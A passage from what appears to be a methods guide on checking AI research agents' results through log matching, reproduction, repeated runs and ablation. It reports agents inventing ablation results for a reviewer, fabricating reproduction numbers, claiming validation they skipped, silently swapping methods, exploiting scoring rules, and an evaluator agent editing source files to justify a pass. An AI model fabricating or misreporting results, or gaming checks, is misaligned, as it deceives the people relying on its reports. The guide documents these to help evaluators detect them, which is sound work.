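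On other problems, the agent's history matters a great deal. *LabBook* (2026) describes an agent that keeps notes and can look up its earlier experiments. On a geometry problem, the agent scored 0.945 after 30 rounds, while independent attempts with the same model levelled off near 0.633. Because the effect of history varies by problem, an evaluator needs to run the comparison on the task in question.

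## Reproduce the reported result

A result can depend on real experiments and still appear wrongly in the paper. The agent may have copied a number from the wrong log, described a method it never ran, or handed over code that works only on its own machine. An evaluator can look for these faults in five steps, which generally rise in both strength and cost. For a claim that the new learning-rate schedule lowers the loss by 1.3%, they are:

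| Step | What the evaluator does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match each number to its run | Find the log entries behind the 1.3% | Minutes of reading, or a script |
| Rerun the code in a clean environment | Train again on a new machine, using only the files the agent handed over | One more pair of training runs |
| Score with the reference evaluator | Measure the loss with a trusted scoring program instead of the agent's copy | A scoring program the agent cannot change |
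| Rebuild the method | Have someone write the code from the description alone | Hours or days of work |
| Test on new data | Compare the schedules on text from another source | New data and more training runs |

The order can change when the model is large, because scoring the saved model takes far less compute than retraining it. Rebuilding the method and testing it on new data both count as replication.

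### Match each number to its run

*Into the Unknown* (2026) is a benchmark that gives an agent a scientific paper and asks it to carry out and write up a follow-up study. Nine agents each attempted 15 problems, and a language-model judge passed 21 of the 135 submissions for integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand to check whether the failures meant that agents often invent their results.

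Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 came from the result the agent had described. The other 53 were unsupported, of which 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in the agent's files. After weighting to represent all the numbers in the submissions, real values attached to the wrong result made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. In one case, an agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value belonged to a baseline. In another, an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log line that recorded a time of 1.57 seconds. Agents also reported standard deviations as means, and results from one seed as averages over several.

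Searching the files for a reported value will not expose these errors, because the value is there. In the labelled samples, such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label a matching value in the files, E:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

If C has eight words, E has five, and they share three, the score is 3/√(10 × 8), or 0.34. The program then repeats the search with ten slightly different values as decoys. It certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

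Of the 85 numbers the program certified, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable, so an uncertified number needs a closer look and should not count as false. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. The labels come from two members of the research team and cover a single benchmark, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

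Agents could avoid most of these errors by inserting numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them. The evaluator should repeat the check after every revision. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), when an AI reviewer asked for more ablations, the writing agent often invented the results, and the review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data stopped this only when it was also given enough real results.

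### Google's audit of 75 papers

A reported number that matches its log may still not reproduce when someone else runs the code. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues tested this at Google in *ScientistOne* (2026), as part of an audit of five research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computer-systems problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between clouds.

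The audit follows a principle called Chain-of-Evidence. As Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, explain it, every claim needs a recorded link to its evidence, and the evidence must actually support the claim. The audit has four checks:

- **Score verification** runs the submitted program on the benchmark's own evaluator and compares the result with the score in the paper.
- **Specification violation** uses a majority vote of language-model judges to find programs that break the task's rules, for example by exploiting the scoring method.
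- **Reference verification** looks up every cited work in scholarly databases.
- **Method-code alignment** uses another majority vote to decide whether the paper describes the algorithm in the code.

| System | Scores confirmed | Programs that broke the rules | References not found | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
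| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The best system, ScientistOne, is the auditors' own. Before it finishes a paper, it checks the claims against logs, references and code, much as the audit does. Its lead is good evidence that such checks work, but weaker evidence that it would win under an audit designed by someone else. Twelve confirmed scores out of 12 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)), at 95% confidence. The one ScientistOne paper that failed the alignment check described a search guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

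The comparison is least fair to The AI Scientist v2, whose standard instructions are written for training machine-learning models. Meng and colleagues had to rewrite many of those instructions, and they advise against comparing this agent with the others on rule-breaking or alignment.

The AI Scientist v2 and AutoResearchClaw each had seven unconfirmed scores, but for different reasons. In four of The AI Scientist v2's cases, the system misattributed a score from a different experiment to the submitted program. One paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation, while the submitted program scored 22.79. These errors did not always favor the system, since one reported score was 4.7% too low. AutoResearchClaw's failures came from missing helper files, a modified copy of the evaluator, and random variation in one task. A low pass rate therefore does not show that a system misreports its results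 unless the cause of each failure is known.

### Set the tolerance first

A rerun may differ slightly from the original even if nothing is wrong, so the evaluator must decide beforehand how large a difference to accept. Meng and colleagues ran each evaluator five times and allowed a relative difference of

max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|),

where s̄ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. If the mean is 80 and σ is 0.4, the tolerance is 3 × 0.4/80, or 1.5%, and any reported score from 78.8 to 81.2 passes.

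Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the evaluator compares one honestly reported score with the mean of five reruns. The difference has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/5), or 1.10σ, so a tolerance of ±3σ equals ±2.74 of these standard deviations. If σ were known exactly, about 0.6% of honest scores would fall outside the tolerance. When σ is estimated from the same five runs, the share rises to about 5%, based on Student's t-distribution. Twenty reruns would bring it below 1%.

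The reruns used to estimate σ must also include the same sources of variation as the reproduction. Rescoring a saved model involves only the evaluator's noise. Retraining it adds variation from seeds and hardware, and rebuilding it adds differences between implementations. AutoResearchClaw's scores on a scheduling task varied by 2–3% because nobody had fixed the seed, and the audit counted some of this variation as failure. Meng and colleagues excluded another task from score verification because its score depended partly on the computer's speed.

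A tolerance on the score can be too loose for a claim about a gain. If the schedule supposedly lowers the loss by 1.3%, a 1% tolerance on the loss would accept a rerun in which it fell by only about 0.3%, well below the smallest useful effect of 0.9%. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, add a second condition, that the method must still beat the baseline if it did so originally:

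sign(m − b) = sign(m* − b*) and |m − m*|/|m*| ≤ ε

Here m and b are the new scores of the method and the baseline, m* and b* are their original scores, and ε is the tolerance. This catches a reversal, but a gain of 0.3% would still pass. For the schedule, the evaluator should therefore set a tolerance on the reduction itself.

### Rebuild the method from its description

Someone who writes new code from the description, without seeing the agent's code, is unlikely to repeat a bug in it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) imposed the same restriction on agents that reproduced the results of 48 social-science papers. The agents received the original data and an extracted description of the methods, but never saw the paper, its code or its results.

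The new code may leave out part of the method, even if it runs without errors. Yu and colleagues built a system called ABE-Ralph, which turns a paper's methods and claims into a list of requirements and checks an agent's work against them. They found problems in 17 of 30 attempts to reproduce published machine-learning methods, often several in the same attempt:

| Failure | Attempts affected | Example |
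|---|---|---|
| Stopping early but claiming full validation | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Changing the protocol without saying so | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from a pretrained one |
| Replacing the core method | 5 | A text generator failed to compile, so the agent looked up exact matches instead |
| Running at too small a scale | 4 | Simple networks beat the proposed one, reversing the paper's conclusion |
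| Saving correct numbers under unexpected names | 2 | The checking program reported an error although the scores were right |

These failures can mislead in both directions. Replacing the method with a lookup can produce the expected score and seem to confirm an untested claim. A test at too small a scale can seem to refute a true claim if the method's advantage appears only in larger runs.

The person or agent reproducing the result must hand over a run record too, because reproductions can also be fabricated. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compared reproduction from PDFs with reproduction from structured research records, and agents fabricated results in three runs. In two of them, the agent could not finish training and reported plausible values that it had never computed.

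### False claim, broken environment or ambiguous description

A failed reproduction is evidence against a claim only if the evaluator can rule out other explanations. Running a baseline with a known score in the same environment is a useful control. If the baseline also falls short of that score, the evaluator should repair the environment before judging the new method.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do next |
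|---|---|---|
| The code stops because a file or package is missing | Broken environment or incomplete files | Restore the missing part from the run record and rerun |
| The baseline misses its known score | Broken environment or wrong evaluator | Check software versions, hardware and scoring code |
| Two reasonable readings of the method give different results | Ambiguous description | Run both and see which one matches the original code |
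| The agent's own log contradicts its paper | False statement in the paper | Correct the statement and see whether the conclusion survives |
| The baseline matches, the method follows the description, and repeated runs miss the tolerance | False claim or a lucky original run | Repeat both methods with fresh seeds |

Complicated training procedures are particularly hard to reproduce from their descriptions. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, the structured records raised agents' success rate by about 20 percentage points on three papers whose PDFs only outlined such procedures. If one reading of an ambiguous description reproduces the result, the claim may be true, but the agent should correct the description to cover only that version.

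It also helps to record missing evidence separately from contradictions. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results, from 144 AI-written papers by reading and running the code. The agent verified 50.0% of the claims and found that the code or its results contradicted 21.2%. It could not settle the other 28.8% because files were missing or the evidence was insufficient. A reader given only the 50% pass rate might assume that the other half of the claims were false.

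Most of the contradictions (16.8% of all claims) concerned the experiment itself, such as a fixed number in the code where the paper described a measurement. The reported value differed from the actual result in only 3.0%. Of these 206 values, 86% conflicted with logs or files that the agent had already saved, while the checker found 10% only by running the code. For this kind of error, reading the existing files catches most of what a full rerun would.

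Human reviewers checked the 144 claims flagged in 30 papers and agreed with the checker on 142, so the contradictions are probably real. They did not look for errors the checker had missed. The contradiction rate ranged from 0.4% of claims for FARS, a 2026 system, to 53.6% for rejected papers from the Agents4Science conference, so the overall rate is a poor guide to any particular agent.

### Checks that run the code and try new data

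In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) combined several of these steps in MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator built on Claude Code. They tested it on 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Agents produced ten of the outputs by replicating published research and ten by working on open-ended questions, and people wrote the other ten.

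MechEvalAgent checks three properties:

- **Coherence:** whether the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions agree.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs and the results come back. One agent repeats the experiment without access to the report, and another compares the results.
- **Generalizability:** whether the finding holds for another model, new data or a related task.

It runs each evaluation three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

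In one project, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. This counted as a mismatch even though the new value was better. According to the code, the agent had measured the correlation on only the first 20 examples, which it did not disclose. A rule that accepted any score at least as good as the original would have missed this.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of judgements. When Bai and colleagues let it read the code but not run it, or gave it only the report, average agreement fell to about 45%, and it marked too many items as failed. The complete version found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, plus 51 they had not. It usually took less than half an hour to evaluate an agent's project, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours.

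The experts were three of the study's own authors. Only one of them assessed each output, so nobody can tell how often two experts would have agreed, or whether 80% is close to the best possible. The authors also gave the evaluator's explanations an average rating of more than 4.7 out of 5. Outside experts might give lower ratings and might not accept all 51 additional problems.

The generalizability results need particular caution because MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether the early layers of another model played a broadly similar role, which the human experts considered too weak a test. MechEvalAgent also needs supervision. In early trials, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access to those files and used version control to detect changes.

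### How well agents reproduce papers

Agents could make reproduction much cheaper, but a failed attempt is weak evidence against a result if the agent often fails on sound ones. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they fixed one result, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance. One target was 79.42% accuracy for a method that adapts an image-recognition model to satellite pictures. Four agents attempted every paper once, and another model graded the attempts using the logs and outputs rather than the agents' reports.

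| What the paper's authors had released | Best agent | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

More computing time would probably not have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents usually ran the original code where it existed, and tested each part they had to rebuild before starting long runs. Agents were unreliable judges of their own work, reporting 128 successes when the grader confirmed 73.

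In another 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but its results fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, chance, the hardware or the original paper was responsible, because no person tried to reproduce the same results on the same machines. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best current agents may do considerably better.

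These rates show how little one failed attempt should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose that a claim has an 80% chance of being true, that an agent reproduces true results 41% of the time, and that it never reproduces false ones. After one failure, the chance that the claim is true is

(0.8 × 0.59) / (0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2) = 0.70.

If the agent has to rebuild the method and succeeds 15% of the time, the chance falls only to 77%. Teams of people working with agents also reach different verdicts on the same paper. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, participants in a public challenge examined 2,226 conference papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them.

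### Wrong results that reproduce

A successful reproduction is stronger evidence than a failed one, but it confirms only that the procedure gives the reported result. Rerunning the same code with the same seed will also reproduce a false gain that came from leakage or from picking the best-scoring of 40 useless schedules. Even rewriting the code from scratch can repeat an unfair comparison with an untuned baseline, because the new programmer will follow the same description.

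In one example from Google's audit, a DeepScientist program worked on a task that rewards reuse of stored data. It moved values between the columns of a table, which raised its score but made the table meaningless. The score passed verification, and because only two of five judges flagged the program, the audit counted it as following the rules.

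## Repeat the work to measure chance variation

To find out how much of a result is luck, the evaluator has to vary something that chance decided the first time. A research agent's result offers five places to do this:

| What the evaluator repeats | What stays the same | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The trained model | Dependence on which items happened to be in the test |
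| Seeds | The program | Dependence on random choices during training |
| Implementations | The written idea | Dependence on how someone coded it |
| Whole agent runs | The language model, harness, task and starting information | Dependence on the path the agent happened to take |
| Language models | The task and data | Dependence on one model's knowledge and habits |

For the learning-rate schedule, the evaluator could score the trained models on other passages, retrain them from new seeds, or have someone reimplement the idea behind the schedule. The evaluator could also rerun the agent's overnight search, with the same language model or a different one.

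Repeated runs can take very different paths and still reach similar results. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes three separate runs of a team of agents that improves the training of a small language model. The teams pursued different ideas, but their final losses were 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. Results may vary more on tasks that need a new insight. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), repeated runs mostly reproduced gains from engineering, such as switching to a stronger existing model, while gains from insights varied more.

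### A paired interval

The schedule test trains the model with both schedules from each of 24 seeds. Let dᵢ be the reduction in loss for seed i, as a percentage of the old schedule's average loss. The 95% confidence interval for the average reduction is

d̄ ± t × s/√n,

where d̄ is the mean of the differences, s is their standard deviation, n is the number of pairs, and t is 2.07 for 24 pairs. Suppose that d̄ is 1.3 and s is 0.6 (both numbers invented). The standard error is 0.6/√24, or 0.12, and the interval runs from 1.05% to 1.55%. Its lower end is above the smallest useful effect of 0.9%, so the schedule passes.

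Pairing makes the interval narrower when the same seed affects both schedules in a similar way, for example by fixing the starting weights and the order of the training text. A lucky seed then lowers both losses, and most of the luck cancels in the difference. If each loss has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the two have a correlation of 0.72, the difference has a standard deviation of

√(0.8² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.72 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.6.

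An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the same data as two separate groups of 24 runs would get an interval of 0.84% to 1.76%, and the schedule would fail. Evaluators can also pair results by test item if both methods answer the same items.

This interval describes how much the results of these two schedules would vary with new seeds. It does not include variation from having another programmer implement the idea or from running the agent's search again.

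### The same idea in new code

An agent usually submits one program, but in its paper it often makes a claim about the idea behind that program. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the program and the idea can differ. They described each idea on a card that specified what a program had to do and left other choices open. AI systems then wrote a program from each card several times, in separate sessions.

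One card called for adding the products of pairs of input variables. Three programs that followed it changed accuracy by +2.2, +0.4 and −1.7 percentage points. An agent that wrote only the first program would have reported a success, and one that wrote only the third would probably have dropped the idea. The test had only 231 items, so these changes amount to five, one and four items. Some of the spread may therefore come from the small test.

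The study covers 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks, each of which involves predicting a category from a table of data. The main experiment used 18 of the tasks, with four ideas for each, such as stopping training early or removing uninformative variables. For every idea, five programs were candidates for selection and twelve fresh programs served as a reference. The selection rule picked the idea whose five candidates had the best average score on development data, and kept the best of those five. Ning and colleagues then scored the selected program and the fresh programs on separate final data. They had already seen some final-data results for 12 of the tasks in an earlier round, but they fixed the comparison and the selections before scoring the new programs.

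They ran everything with two coding methods. One allowed up to four calls to a model, and the other gave an agent a full editing session. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy over the baseline, with penalties for programs that failed or did not follow their card.

| | Limited calls | Agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
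| Difference (95% interval) | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) |
| Median difference across tasks | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lowest mean difference after removing one task | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The selected programs' gains were measured on data that played no part in the selection, so they do not include the usual inflation of a winner's score. On the development data, the gains were 0.24 and 0.68 points higher. Programs that beat others for the same idea on one set of data tended to beat them on the other, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, so part of the remaining advantage was real. Someone who reuses the selected code can therefore expect the larger gain on average, while someone who codes the idea again can expect between a fifth and a half of it.

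On a typical task the selected program had almost no advantage, so the average hides large differences between tasks. Ning and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling whole tasks, because programs for one task share its data and difficulty. They drew 18 tasks at random with replacement, averaged the differences, and repeated this 20,000 times. The intervals are wide because a few tasks produced most of the effect.

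Crashes also contributed to the differences, because a fresh program that crashed counted as a loss of 10% of the baseline's accuracy. When Ning and colleagues included only programs that ran and that a model judged faithful to their cards, the differences fell to 0.29 and 0.33 points. The interval for the second included zero, and removing a single task cut it from 0.33 to 0.01 points. The experiment is good evidence that selected code can make an idea look much better than it is on some tasks, but weak evidence that it usually does.

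The study's four primary tests addressed a different question, which was how to choose between ideas. They compared using the average score of three programs with using the maximum, and using the score of one program with using the average of five. None found a significant difference, with every p-value at least 0.56 after correction for multiple tests. Averaging may still help, because the two rules in each comparison tied on 8 to 11 of the 18 tasks, which left few tasks to reveal a difference. With limited calls, the estimated benefit of averaging five programs instead of using one was 0.00 points, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.34. The main experiment used only one family of models and small programs, so its figures may not carry over to large training projects.

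### More programs or more seeds

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend it on new programs or on new seeds. Let σ_M be the standard deviation between programs for the same idea, and σ_R the standard deviation between seeds for the same program. With J independent programs and K seeds for each, the variance of the idea's average score is

v(J, K) = σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK).

Extra seeds shrink only the second term. If σ_M is 1.0 point and σ_R is 0.3, the standard errors are:

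| Programs (J) | Seeds per program (K) | Training runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.33 |

Training one program with five seeds barely reduces the error compared with using one seed, while spreading the five training runs over five programs more than halves it. These standard deviations are close to those Ning and colleagues measured in their main experiment, 1.17 and 0.46 points with limited calls and 0.98 and 0.45 with agent sessions. About 78% of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. For those programs, an error bar based on the seeds would have had zero width, even though another program for the same idea could easily have scored a point higher or lower.

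New programs usually cost more than new seeds. Let c_M be the cost of writing and checking a program and c_R the cost of one training run, so that a budget B pays for J = B/(c_M + Kc_R) programs. Substituting this into the variance gives

v = (σ_M² + σ_R²/K)(c_M + Kc_R)/B.

Only two of the terms in this product depend on K: σ_M²c_R K, which rises with K, and σ_R²c_M/K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of seeds per program is

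K* = (σ_R/σ_M) × √(c_M/c_R).

K must be a whole number, and two seeds per program are better than one only if c_M/c_R is greater than 2σ_M²/σ_R². In the example, writing and checking a program would have to take more than 22 times as long as a training run. In the study, the thresholds were 13.0 and 9.5, but writing and checking a program took only 2.6 and 3.7 times as long as a training run, so one seed per program was better.

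The answer depends on the idea. For programs that stopped training early, seeds caused most of the variation, so an evaluator should first run a small pilot with at least two programs and two seeds for each. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent, but all the programs face the same test items. Ning and colleagues estimated that the limited number of items caused 22% of the variance between programs with limited calls and 32% with agent sessions. A larger test would reduce that part of the variance.

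### One run counts once

All the seeds and test items in the schedule test examine the one schedule that the agent submitted. For a claim about the agent, they amount to a single observation, because every one of them depends on the same decisions. With R agent runs, each scored on n fresh items, the variance of the average score is

σ_run²/R + σ_item²/(Rn).

Suppose an agent builds a classifier that gets 80% of 10,000 items right. The standard error from the items is 0.4 points. If the accuracy of the agent's classifiers has a standard deviation of 5 points from run to run, one run estimates the agent's average performance with a standard error of 5.0 points, and testing on a million items would not reduce it. Averaging four runs would cut it to 2.5 points.

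A significance test does not replace repeated runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a small p-value from a single run of each method describes a difference between those two runs and cannot establish that the methods differ.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured chance variation across 60,000 attempts at software repairs. The study ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times on the same 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even when the model was set to always pick its most likely next token (a word or part of a word), because small numerical differences in the computation still changed some tokens. In one example, two runs had identical reasoning for 93 tokens and then differed in a phrase.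 One run went on to search a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

If σ is the standard deviation of an agent's success rate between runs, the number of runs each of two agents needs to reveal a true difference of δ is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers all 500 tasks, and the conclusion applies only to those tasks.

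Agents' research conclusions vary between runs, as their scores do. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), each agent analysed the same simulated financial datasets three times. When the data contained no real effect, the three strongest models each reached the same verdict in all three runs on 70–85% of the datasets, and Qwen3-32B did so on 45%. Each figure comes from only 20 datasets, but the data did not change between runs, so the agents caused all of the disagreement.

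A mean with a standard deviation can hide how individual runs turned out. In FIRE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rediscover known findings, Wang and colleagues reported a score of 66.7 ± 47.1 for Claude Code on one task. With three runs scored from 0 to 100, the only scores that fit are 100, 100 and 0, so the agent recovered the finding completely in two runs and missed it completely in the third. Listing the three scores would be clearer.

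### Success once and success every time

With repeated runs, an evaluator can report how often an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k, and how often it succeeds in all k, known as pass^k. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a task solved in four of ten runs, the chance that three of those runs include a success is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. The chance that all three are successes is 4/120, or 3%.

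The evaluator has to compute these for each task and then average them. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged a 34.4% success rate. If every task were equally hard, the agent would be expected to succeed at least once in five attempts on 88% of tasks, and all five times on 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others never.

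Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, provide figures for newer models on a task closer to research. An agent runs experiments on a simulated system with hidden equations, such as two competing populations, and proposes a model of it. The agent succeeds if its model predicts new experiments accurately enough. Four agents had three attempts at each system, and their counts give these rates:

| Agent | Systems | Average success | At least once in three | Three times in three |
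|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 20 | 62% | 80% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 48% | 70% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 80 | 22% | 31% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 20% | 28% | 13% |

GPT 6 Astra could solve four-fifths of its systems but was reliable on only two-fifths. Across the two strongest agents, another run succeeded in 34 of 40 cases where the first had succeeded and in 12 of 40 where the first had failed. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that such an agent cannot solve a problem.

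Total scores were much steadier. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 systems in its three rounds. If the aim is only to estimate an average success rate, more tasks are usually a better use of money than more repeats. Ji and colleagues calculated that three runs on each of 27 systems would give an estimate with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one run on each of 80. But single runs cannot distinguish an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that has a 50% chance of solving each task, so measuring reliability requires repeating at least some tasks.

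Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a direct measure of consistency. If p̂ is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

This measure is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. It is also too high on average when there are few runs. With five runs and a true success rate of 50%, it averages 0.2 by chance alone, instead of 0.

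Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on two benchmarks covering everyday assistance and customer service. Outcome consistency stayed low, and their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and calibrated confidence, improved much less than accuracy. Neither benchmark involves research, but the results are a reason not to infer reliability from rising success rates.

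The best of several runs is a useful measure when someone can tell which run succeeded, for example with a proof checker. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents that analyse microscope images, had no such check without the correct answers. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and the scores of three identical runs differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of the combinations of agent and task. The best-of-three scores of five of the six agents were within 0.04 of each other, but neither the quality of the procedure nor the time spent identified the best run. In a sample of 20 runs, an expert's marks for procedure had a correlation of −0.03 with the actual scores, and the longest run was the best in only 20 of the 70 cases where the three runs disagreed. For open-ended research without a dependable check, the average and the rate of repeated success are therefore more realistic guides than the best of several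 runs.

### When copies of an agent agree

Consistent agents can all be wrong. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 the same open-ended project. Each agent had up to a week to search a database of 12,499 metal-organic frameworks (crystals full of tiny pores) for the best material for storing methane. The agents all used the same simulation settings but chose their own strategies. A randomly chosen half also had to pass seven checks, including a fresh run of their main calculation.

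The agents soon took different approaches. Some trained models to predict which materials were worth simulating, others ran quick simulations of thousands of materials, and eight designed new structures. They still found mostly the same good materials. Eleven reported the same copper-based framework, with a capacity of about 200 cm³ of methane per cm³ of material. Kim separately simulated 2,344 structures from the database and found that agents had reported all of the nine best. This is good evidence that the search worked, but weaker evidence about real materials, because Kim's calculation used the same simulation settings as the agents.

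Fifteen of the 16 agents, however, named a different entry as the best, with a capacity of about 207. That entry was defective because whoever prepared the database had removed the charged molecules between the real material's layers along with the solvent, so the simulation treated the gaps as room for methane. The remaining agent avoided the mistake only because it never examined the entry.

Repetition made the wrong answer look very precise. The 15 values had a standard deviation of 0.12, so a 95% interval for their mean would extend only about 0.07 to either side. If each agent's error is a shared part b plus an individual part eᵢ, the average error of n agents is

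b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

Using more agents shrinks the second part but does not change b. Here b came from the database and was large enough to lift the entry about 7 units above the best sound material.

Agreement among the agents did not distinguish the sound finding from the false one. Kim calculated that if three of the 16 agents were picked at random, there was a 98% chance that at least one would report the leading sound material, and at least two were certain to name the defective entry as the best. The rate of 15 out of 16 estimates how often another copy of this agent would make the same claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.

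The enforced checks did not catch the error either. All eight agents that had to reproduce their main result did so, but seven of them still chose the defective entry. Only one of the other eight agents reproduced its main result. At least ten agents noted something odd about the defective entry, such as its low density or exposed copper atoms, and took this as the reason for its high capacity. One calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

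Repeating the project with a different language model would test whether the mistake was specific to Claude Opus 5. Another model might detect the missing charge, but it would start from the same faulty file, so matching results would not be independent confirmation. To get that, the evaluator has to use a different source of data, here by comparing the winning entry with the published crystal structure, which includes the missing molecules.

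## Remove parts to find what caused the gain

Repeated runs can confirm that a method beats its baseline. But an agent has usually changed several things at once, and only one of them may have helped. Ablation can identify the parts that do nothing, so anyone who reuses the method can leave them out.

### Choosing the parts

The agent's paper describes the changes the agent considers important, so it is a poor guide to what to test. Comparing the submitted code with the baseline reveals every difference, including a longer training run that the paper may not mention. The evaluator can then group changes that make sense only together, such as a new layer and the setting that controls its size.

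Some parts cannot be removed because later parts can't be built without them. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies how to pay contributors to contests in which each entry builds on the last. In all 24 pairs of contributions tested in one contest, the later proof could not be built without the earlier solver's work. This showed that the later work depended on the earlier work, but there was no score to show how much. An evaluator who can't remove a part can replace it with something simpler, or treat it and the part that depends on it as one.

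### What to put in its place

When a part is removed, something else always runs in its place, even if it is only the baseline's default. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes an agent with a step that condenses long program logs. Without this step, the agent received the raw logs, which added hundreds of lines to its instructions in each cycle, and its success rate on 35 tasks fell from 89% to 51%. The result shows that condensed logs work better than raw ones, but cutting the logs short might have worked nearly as well as condensing them. Each version also ran only once.

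To test a part of a neural network, researchers may replace its output with zero, its average value or its value on another input. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a poor substitute can cause extra damage by feeding misleading information to the rest of the network. The paper instead uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, and finds that the extra damage from older substitutes is typically much larger than the effect that remains with this constant.

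If the agent claims that a part's design matters, the best substitute for that part is an ordinary one of the same size. Deleting a new kind of layer instead would also make the network smaller, which alone could lower the score.

### Retuning and equal compute

The agent tuned its other settings with the part in place, which puts the version without it at a disadvantage. Suppose a part lets the model train at a higher learning rate. If the evaluator removes the part and keeps the high rate, training may fail, and the part will seem essential even though lowering the rate would have prevented the failure.

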